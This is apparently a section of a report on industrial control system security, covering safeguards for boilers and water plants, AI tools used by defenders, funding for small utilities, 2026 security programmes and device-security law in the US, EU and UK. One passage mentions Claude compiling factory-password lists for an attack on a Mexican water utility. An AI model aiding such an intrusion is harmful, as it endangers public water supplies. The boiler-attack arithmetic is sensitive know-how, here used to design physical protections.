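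The main task in an exercise of this kind is often working out how many people are needed. Suppose a utility has 12 pumping stations, each needs a visit every two hours, and a visit takes 20 minutes including the drive. One operator can cover six stations, so the utility needs two per shift and at least six people a day. In many rural systems, according to Tisdale, one person runs the plant, reads the meters and answers the phone, sometimes with a part-time helper. A utility like that may be able to operate manually for an afternoon but not for a week.

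### Engineering for consequence

The measures described so far are meant to keep false commands from reaching the machinery. The US Department of Energy developed another approach, called cyber-informed engineering, which works on the last two links. Engineers assume that the digital defences have failed, choose the few outcomes that must not happen, and change the equipment so that no command can cause them. A more demanding version for the most important sites has four phases, in which a team identifies critical functions, works out how an attacker would compromise them, and then selects changes to the equipment and how people operate it.

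Plant owners who choose which outcomes to prevent must accept the risk of some others. In January 2024, intruders made water storage tanks overflow in Texas towns, which lost tens of thousands of gallons. An owner might reasonably accept that risk and spend the money on preventing a chlorine overdose instead.

Suppose a hospital's steam boiler holds 2,000 kg of water and has a 1,000 kW burner. It normally runs at 7 bar and 170°C. The vessel's limit is 10 bar, which the steam reaches at 184°C. An intruder takes control of the PLC, runs the burner at full power and closes the steam outlet. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree at this temperature takes about 4.4 kJ.

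time to the limit = mass × heat per degree × temperature rise ÷ power

= 2,000 × 4.4 × 14 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 123 seconds

Two minutes is too little time to rely on an operator. If the intruder instead stops the feed pump, the boiler keeps turning about 0.5 kg of water into steam every second. With 300 kg of water above the safe minimum, its tubes start to run dry after ten minutes.

| Outcome to prevent | How an intruder could cause it | Protection outside the network |
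| --- | --- | --- |
| The vessel bursts | Full burner power with the steam outlet closed | A spring-loaded relief valve, and a pressure switch wired to cut power to the fuel valve |
| The boiler runs dry | Burner on, feed pump off | A float switch wired to the same fuel valve, which someone must reset by hand |
| The hospital has no heat for days | Disabled controllers | A second boiler with its own hand controls |

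The fuel valve closes when power is lost, as in most safety systems. The relief valve has to release steam at least as fast as the burner can make it, about 0.5 kg per second. Boiler rules in many countries already require most of these parts, but later changes can undo the protection. An owner might replace the float switch with a networked sensor to save on inspections, or fit a 1,500 kW burner and keep the old relief valve, which would then be too small.

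The intruder can still shut the boiler down. The protective switches make that easier, because anything that trips them stops the heat, so the third row needs a different answer from the first two. Simple hardware also does little against slow damage. If the intruder changes the chemicals that prevent corrosion, the boiler may weaken for months without exceeding any limit, and only a person testing water samples would detect the change.

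Idaho has gone furthest in applying the approach to public water projects. Wright reports that 66% of the state-funded projects for 2026 committed to using it, rising to 85% for 2027. These figures count commitments and don't measure how many dangerous outcomes the projects removed. Wright runs the laboratory's programme for the method, so she has a professional interest in its spread. The reasoning is still sound, because a relief valve works equally well whether the attacker is a novice, a state or an AI agent.

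### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders are using AI most visibly to find flaws in software. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Duke Energy and other American electricity companies gained access to Anthropic's security tools in late summer 2026. The tools use Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organisations, many of them through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026.

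A vulnerability report doesn't protect anyone until the manufacturer writes a patch and the owner installs it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that its partners had found many flaws but that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws faster may even temporarily increase the risk to equipment that stays in service for 15 years and can be stopped only during planned outages, if attackers learn of the flaws before owners can act.

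AI can also help an owner rehearse attacks. In the summer of 2025, the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Faster rehearsals let defenders repeat the same attack after changing a firewall rule and see whether the change worked. The laboratory did not report a side-by-side trial with human experts, and Claude Sonnet 4 is now well behind the best models.

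The figures on analysing logs, the records of network activity, come from companies describing their own products. POWER's *Project Glasswing* reports that Amazon's cloud business cut the time its engineers spend analysing logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. It also cites Palo Alto Networks research in which 75% of breaches had left warning signs in existing logs that nobody acted on. Both figures come from office and cloud systems, so they are weak evidence about plants, but they suggest that a model that sorts alarms could be more useful than one that produces more of them.

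Decoys are another use. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, are building software that imitates entire industrial networks, with language models producing the replies. An intruder would waste time on fake controllers. Employees have no reason to contact these controllers, so almost any message to one is suspicious, which makes decoys a promising way to reduce false alarms. Mavroudis (2025) announced the project's code in *Smoke and Mirrors* but gave no measured results. There is better evidence for decoys in general from the large Polish heating plant, where decoy files helped save more than 100 computers, though those files did not need a language model.

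In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint said that AI makes it affordable to build protection for equipment of which only a dozen units exist, but that people would still have to take responsibility for decisions that affect a running process. The UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre promote three uses of AI, according to the institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. People would have to take responsibility for these uses too, although the first two can go wrong without stopping a pump.

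### Money and staff at small utilities

Critics say small utilities cannot follow official advice. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, which supply homes year-round. Tisdale, a former White House official who now runs a policy consultancy, told Congress that more than 91% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people each, and more than 81% serve fewer than 3,300.

The basic problem for small utilities is the cost of security per customer. If a security specialist costs $120,000 a year, a utility with 300,000 customers pays 40 cents per customer, while one with 3,300 pays about $36. Tisdale estimates that security tools cost three to five times more per person in small communities, and says that rural security jobs take about 70% longer to fill than other computing jobs. She also says that 57% of rural water operators plan to retire within ten years, which threatens manual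 operation too.

Federal money often comes in a form that small towns can't use. One grant programme, which Tisdale helped design, requires a town to contribute its own money, pay the bills and claim the rest back later. The EPA's main water funds mostly offer loans, with terms of up to 40 years. The Department of Energy has an energy security office with about $200 million a year, but no agency has an equivalent role for water. Even free help can go unused. Wright reports that water utilities make up less than 5% of attendees at her laboratory's free industrial security courses.

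The objection is strong for continuous monitoring but weaker for the first steps. Changing a factory password costs almost nothing, and the quick closure of the exposed water screens shows that small utilities will act when someone tells them exactly what to fix. Disconnecting a distant pump costs more, because someone then has to drive out to it. Larger towns have the problem too. An EPA survey in 2024 found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 drinking water systems that together served 26 million people, an average of about 268,000 each.

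### The programmes of 2026

The White House launched Project Watershed 250, a cybersecurity pilot for water systems, in Texas on 31 August 2026. It had been preparing the project since months before the summer's attacks, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* says participating utilities will receive assessments, hands-on help with repairs and new defensive measures. The help is free and lasts six months, and the companies involved include Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Dragos, according to GovTech's *Texas Cyber Command Joins Federal Water Sector Cybersecurity Pilot*.

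Small utilities lack hands-on repair more than anything else, so the design seems right. But six months is short, and a fixed controller can become insecure again once the visitors leave. The federal government had also weakened its ability to continue the work. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the government had spent the previous year cutting resources at CISA, which would normally lead that work.

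Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which began on 8 October, offers AI models, on-site engineers and threat research. It works through security companies and the integrators that build control systems, so it could reach a small utility that would never use an AI model itself, if the utility's integrator takes part. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a description of the equipment as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

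Anthropic has separately promised up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 each for smaller ones, according to StateScoop. If every award were $100,000, 150 governments would benefit. The credits pay only for the use of Anthropic's models, so they can't fund physical work such as installing a float switch. OpenAI's similar programme gives water systems and electricity providers access to its models and includes a pilot to train state and local staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Both companies sell the kind of models that attackers have used, so they have a responsibility to help, but they also have a commercial reason to present AI as the remedy.

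On 20 October Dragos, SANS and the consultancy Accenture announced a foundation that will give up to 500 utilities free monitoring software, equipment, installation and training. Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) put its initial value at about $10 million and said more than 50,000 organisations would qualify. The 500 utilities are at most 1% of those eligible, and the foundation's value works out at about $20,000 for each of them. At that rate, reaching 50,000 organisations would cost about $1 billion.

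The foundation comes closest to providing the kind of detection that Dragos itself argues for. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that Accenture will configure the software and provide continuing support, which should help with false alarms. A plant with one operator will still need somebody to respond at night. The partners also benefit. Accenture has agreed to buy a majority of Dragos for $3.25 billion, according to CyberScoop, and utilities that start with free software may later become paying customers.

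### Which controls reduce attacks

The August advisory does not estimate how much any of its steps reduces the risk. According to CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*, the organisers of the Texas pilot say they want to "find out what works", an admission that officials do not know.

Counting attacks for six months will not show whether the help works. If one utility in 500 suffers a serious attack each year, 200 utilities would suffer an average of 0.2 attacks during a six-month trial, so there would probably be none even if the help were useless. Researchers would need 20,000 utilities in an unprotected comparison group to expect 20 attacks there in the same period.

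Existing records can also be misleading. A utility that installs monitoring will find intrusions it would have missed before, so it may record more attacks as its security improves. Utilities that adopt many controls also tend to be larger and better staffed, so it is hard to tell how much any one control contributed to their results.

Researchers can measure how well some protections work without waiting for an attack. They can count how many controllers are still off the internet a year after a visit, time how long staff take to notice a harmless staged intrusion, and record how many hours a crew can keep the water flowing with the controllers switched off.

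## Secure design, updates and the law for device makers

A plant owner can disconnect a controller or filter the traffic that reaches it, but usually only the maker can fix a flaw in its firmware or change how it checks a password. Until recently, the law in most countries let makers decide whether to do so. Laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union now require some of these measures, mostly for new products.

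### What a maker can build in

The cheapest improvement is to give every unit a different password, generated at random in the factory and printed on the label. This defeats lists of factory passwords like the one Claude compiled in the attack on the Mexican water utility. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a guidance document for makers, warns against passwords that are the same on each device, difficult to change or easy to guess. For operations that could hurt someone if a stranger ordered them, it also recommends requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, which neither an attacker abroad nor an AI agent can do.

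Signed updates already protect some cars. The maker calculates a short fingerprint of the firmware file and locks it with a secret key. The device unlocks that fingerprint with a matching public key, calculates its own from the file it received, and installs the file only if the two fingerprints are identical. Verified start-up does a similar check each time the device starts. A small program fixed permanently in the chip checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the control software.

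A valid signature proves only that the firmware came from the maker. Old versions with known flaws have valid signatures too, so the device should also refuse any version older than the one it is running. Otherwise, signatures would not stop a downgrade like the one in Lviv. Signatures also don't stop an attacker from sending a false set point in the right format.

Much firmware contains other companies' software, so one flaw can affect many makers. The FDA cites URGENT/11, a group of flaws in widely used third-party software that raised safety concerns about a broad range of medical devices. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, lets a maker quickly find which of its products contain a faulty component, if that component is listed. European law will require makers to list at least the top-level components, so the list could still omit a faulty component contained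 within another.

Someone who finds a flaw needs a way to tell the maker privately. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder and the maker agree to publish the details once a fix is ready or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. The maker should also state how long it will keep issuing fixes, so that buyers can compare the cost per year of support. A €200 controller with three years of support costs about €67 per year, while a €300 one with ten years costs €30.

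### One flaw from report to repair

The Jeep flaw of 2015 is old, but its history is unusually well documented. Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with Fiat Chrysler for nearly nine months when they went public, just after the company had released a fix. Drawing straight lines between the recall's completion figures (38% after three months, 68% after about six and nearly 99% after two years) gives the average wait for a repair:

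average wait ≈ 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.47 + 18 × 0.165 ≈ 6.8 months

Each term multiplies the number of months in a period by the average share of vehicles still unrepaired during it. The result is probably a little high, because repairs tend to come early in each period. Even so, the average vehicle kept the flaw for well over a year after the researchers first contacted the company, though the mobile carrier's quick block protected many vehicles in the meantime.

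A fix for a plant controller can be delayed even longer. The figures in this table are invented, but the causes of delay are common.

| Stage | Days | Why it takes so long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The maker confirms the flaw | 15 | Engineers have to reproduce it on the right model and firmware |
| The maker writes and tests a fix | 75 | Several products share the code, or a supplier has to repair its component first |
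| *The maker publishes the fix* | | |
| The owner identifies the affected controllers | 20 | The inventory is out of date |
| The owner and the vendor test the fix | 40 | A faulty update could stop the process |
| The owner waits for an outage | 120 | The plant cannot stop earlier |

In this example the owner installs the fix 180 days after publication and spends two-thirds of that time waiting for an outage. A faster programmer, human or AI, could shorten the maker's 90 days but would not make the outage happen sooner.

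Good recent figures on these delays come mainly from office equipment. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it examined in firewalls, remote-access gateways and similar internet-facing equipment during the year, and that the median repair took 32 days. Attackers were often faster. The security vendor VulnCheck found that about 32% of the flaws first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2025 had been exploited by the day they were published, up from about 24% in 2024. Most published flaws are never exploited, so the share of all flaws attacked this quickly is much smaller. The figures don't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

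### What faster attacks change

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new firmware to see what the maker changed. A language model that speeds up this comparison would bring forward the day on which they have an exploit, a working method of attack. Counting from publication, the period of exposure is:

exposed days = day of installation − day of exploit, or zero if installation comes first

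| Device | Fix installed | Exposure if the exploit comes on day 30 | Exposure if it comes on day 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant controller | Day 180 | 150 days | 179 days |
| Phone | Day 14 | None | 13 days |

The plant is exposed for 29 more days and the phone for 13 more, but the change matters more for the phone. Installing updates within two weeks used to keep the phone safe and no longer does. The plant was already exposed for five months, so it already needed some other protection, such as isolation from the internet. If that protection works, it should work for another 29 days.

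The phone's maker would have to get the fix installed within a day to return to zero exposure. Automatic updates make that possible, but makers often send an update to a few devices first in case it is faulty, as a CrowdStrike update was in 2024. Medical devices and cars fall between the phone and the plant, because some can receive updates wirelessly overnight while others need a visit to a clinic or garage.

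Isolation becomes even more important if AI helps attackers find flaws before the maker does. If attackers have an exploit 20 days before publication, the phone is exposed for 34 days and the plant for 200, and the owner cannot shorten the first 20 days by updating faster.

### The rules in December 2026

The table compares five sets of rules, including section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024).

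| Rules | Who has to comply | Main duties | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 524B (US) | Anyone seeking permission to sell a medical device that can connect to the internet | A plan for handling flaws, patches and a component list | Refusal of permission; court action |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of most connected products, with lighter duties for importers and distributors | Reporting exploited flaws now; secure design and free security updates from 11 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
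| UN Regulation 155 (EU, Britain and others) | Vehicle makers | Managing cyber risk over the vehicle's life | No approval, so no sales |
| Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (UK) | Makers, importers and distributors of consumer devices | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws and a stated update period | Up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
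| Critical infrastructure protection standards (US grid) | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid and larger power stations | Access controls, regular patch checks and supplier checks | More than $1.5 million per violation per day |

### Medical devices in the United States

Congress enacted section 524B in December 2022. It covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets "can connect" to include a USB port used only for servicing and the magnetic link between an implant and its programmer. The section would therefore cover the pacemakers and insulin pumps that researchers attacked by radio if their makers applied to sell them now.

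The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale. The maker must also issue patches on a regular cycle that it can justify, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The law does not specify a number of days. The FDA accepts that a connected thermometer may need less frequent updates than a surgical robot, but warns that an attacker could use the thermometer to reach other equipment.

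The FDA's strongest sanction is refusing to clear a device before it is first sold. Its guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. The FDA would probably refuse to clear the software if the maker could not supply adequate evidence of safety. The agency reissued the guidance on 3 February 2026. The guidance is not binding, but the statute it explains is.

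A maker that fails to provide the required patches after the sale commits an offence under the same statute. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive it to get paid. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, considers that law alongside the FDA's requirements. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses. The settlement did not establish liability, and the government's case did not depend on anyone having hacked the systems.

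### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European law is much wider. It applies to hardware and software that can connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, so it covers thermostats, solar inverters and PLCs. It also covers a maker's remote service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, but not the maker's other networks. The law exempts medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own rules, as well as ships' equipment covered by a separate directive and products made exclusively for defence.

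Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours. It must give general details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, and it must also tell affected users. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a government page, states that "all entities" must now report, but the Act puts this duty on manufacturers.

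This duty covers products already on the market, including old ones. The attack on French supermarkets came a month after the duty began. If the attackers exploited a flaw in the Danfoss controllers, Danfoss had 24 hours from learning of it to warn the authorities, even about models it no longer updated. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the system worked, because the authorities do not have to publish these early warnings.

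From 11 December 2027, new products must go on sale with no known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. The remote terminal units at the Polish wind farms might well fail that test, because nobody had switched on their firmware check. Makers will have to provide free security updates and fix flaws "without delay", though again the law sets no number of days. Support must last at least five years, or longer if people are likely to use the product for longer. It can be shorter only if they are likely to use the product for less than five years. A controller with an expected life of 15 years should therefore get about 15 years of support, though the maker makes the first estimate of how long it will be used.

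The Act lets makers assess most products themselves but sets stricter checks for a list of "important" products, which includes smart door locks, baby monitors and connected toys. The list does not include programmable logic controllers as a category, which is hard to justify given the harm they could do compared with these consumer products.

Legal 500's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), published in November, still gives December 2027 as the start date for the Act's main duties. A new provision linking the Act to the EU's AI rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* describes a separate proposal that would let companies file reports required by several laws through a single entry point. Member states were still commenting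 on the proposal in early 2026.

### Cars, household devices and the grid

UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle makers to show that they manage cyber risk from development through to cars on the road and have protected each vehicle type. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security vendor VicOne. Suppliers have no direct duty under it. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only the vehicle maker can obtain approval, so it has to pass security requirements on to the firms that supply parts such as the telematics unit. In the United States, carmakers instead certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can demand a recall for a safety defect, as it did with the Jeeps.

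Britain's rules for consumer devices took effect on 29 April 2024. They ban passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every unit, and they require makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The rules don't set a length for that period, so a short one is legal if the maker states it. Exemptions include cars, medical devices and smart meters.

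The American grid standards apply to utilities, not device makers. For the more important systems, a utility must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or make a plan to reduce the risk. A plan can leave a controller unpatched until its next outage, so the standard allows for the problem in the 180-day example but does not remove it. Utilities must also address how suppliers handle security flaws when they buy equipment, which gives makers a commercial reason to improve.

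Regulators have imposed large penalties under these standards, including $10 million in 2019 for 127 violations by a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy. However, the standards generally do not cover local distribution networks or household equipment. An attacker could therefore disturb the grid by switching off a gigawatt of home solar inverters, which these standards do not protect.

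### Old devices and makers that have closed

Most European duties apply to units that reach the market after 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) And Software* notes that products made earlier must also comply if the maker first places them on the market after that date, so older designs get no permanent exemption. But a controller already in a plant stays outside the main rules unless someone substantially modifies it. If a plant replaces one-fifteenth of its controllers each year, only a third will be covered by December 2032 and half by the middle of 2035. The Act also exempts identical spare parts, so owners can keep old machines running, sometimes with their old flaws.

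In the United States, section 524B applies to an existing medical device when the maker has to apply for approval of a change, so it may never cover a hospital's older monitors. The FDA recommends that makers warn users when support is about to end and have a process for transferring the risk to them, but a hospital that receives this warning still has to find the money for a new monitor.

A maker that goes out of business cannot pay for updates or a fine. Under the EU law, it must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. Importers and distributors must also pass on the news, but the law does not require anyone to take over the updates. If a device accepts only firmware signed by its maker, it will reject a fix from anyone else. A maker could leave its signing key and source code with a trusted third party, to be released if it closes, but the key could then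 be stolen from either of them.

Cars often stay on the road for more than a decade after their model goes out of production, so any duties the carmaker still has matter a great deal to owners. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists a request to a UN working party for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, including some in Regulation 155.

### Enforcement and small firms

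The EU can require reports now, but it cannot yet use the Act's own penalty rules to punish a maker that fails to send one. The article on fines applies only from December 2027, 15 months after reporting began. The percentage-based fine will then matter only to companies with a turnover above €600 million, where 2.5% of turnover exceeds the fixed amount of €15 million. Authorities must take a company's size into account, and they cannot fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline.

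Self-assessment leaves much of the work to inspectors, who will have to find the makers that certify insecure products. The Act lets inspectors run coordinated checks and buy devices under cover, but the number they buy will depend on national budgets, which the Act does not set.

Long support is hardest for small makers to afford. Suppose one engineer who monitors flaws and prepares updates costs €100,000 a year. Over five years, that adds €100 to the price of each thermostat if the firm sells 5,000, and 50 cents if it sells a million. Legal 500's *Product Cybersecurity After The CRA* (2026) advises makers to allow for these costs when they design a product. A small firm might instead buy ready-made software from a large supplier. This could be safer in ordinary times, but it would leave more devices open to the same flaw.

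Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reports that small firms can get training and EU funding, but that the technical standards allowing makers of many "important" products to assess themselves are not yet available. Without such standards or an accepted alternative, the maker of a smart lock has to use an outside assessor.

In *Digital Fitness Check* (Dose, Halada and colleagues), Germany's main industry federation argues for removing "non-critical" products from the Act, which it says would greatly reduce the burden while keeping security high. But it is hard to decide which products are harmless. The European Union included less critical devices because attackers can use them to get into a network and move on to other equipment. In the Mirai attacks, cameras that mattered little individually did serious damage together. Reducing the paperwork for simple products seems a better concession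 than letting them keep a shared password.

Injured people may also gain a stronger claim. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A maker that fails to supply a security update could have to compensate someone hurt as a result. The victim would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, which could be difficult if the device keeps few records.

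### Whether the rules have changed products

The clearest change so far is in cars. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU because the model's older electronics did not meet the UN rules, though it kept selling the car elsewhere. This shows that the rules affected what people could buy, but it is weaker evidence that the cars still on sale are hard to attack.

The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, surveyed makers of household devices and found that the share with a public policy for receiving reports of security flaws rose from about 10% in 2018 to 27% in 2022. The British rules were not yet in force, though some makers may have been preparing for them. Customers and security researchers were also pressing for such policies. A maker can publish a contact address without repairing the flaws that people report.

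The EU's coordinated inspections could provide better evidence if authorities test similar products from before and after December 2027 and publish the results. ENISA's first report on trends in the flaws that makers disclose is due by September 2028, and the European Commission must evaluate the whole Act by December 2030.
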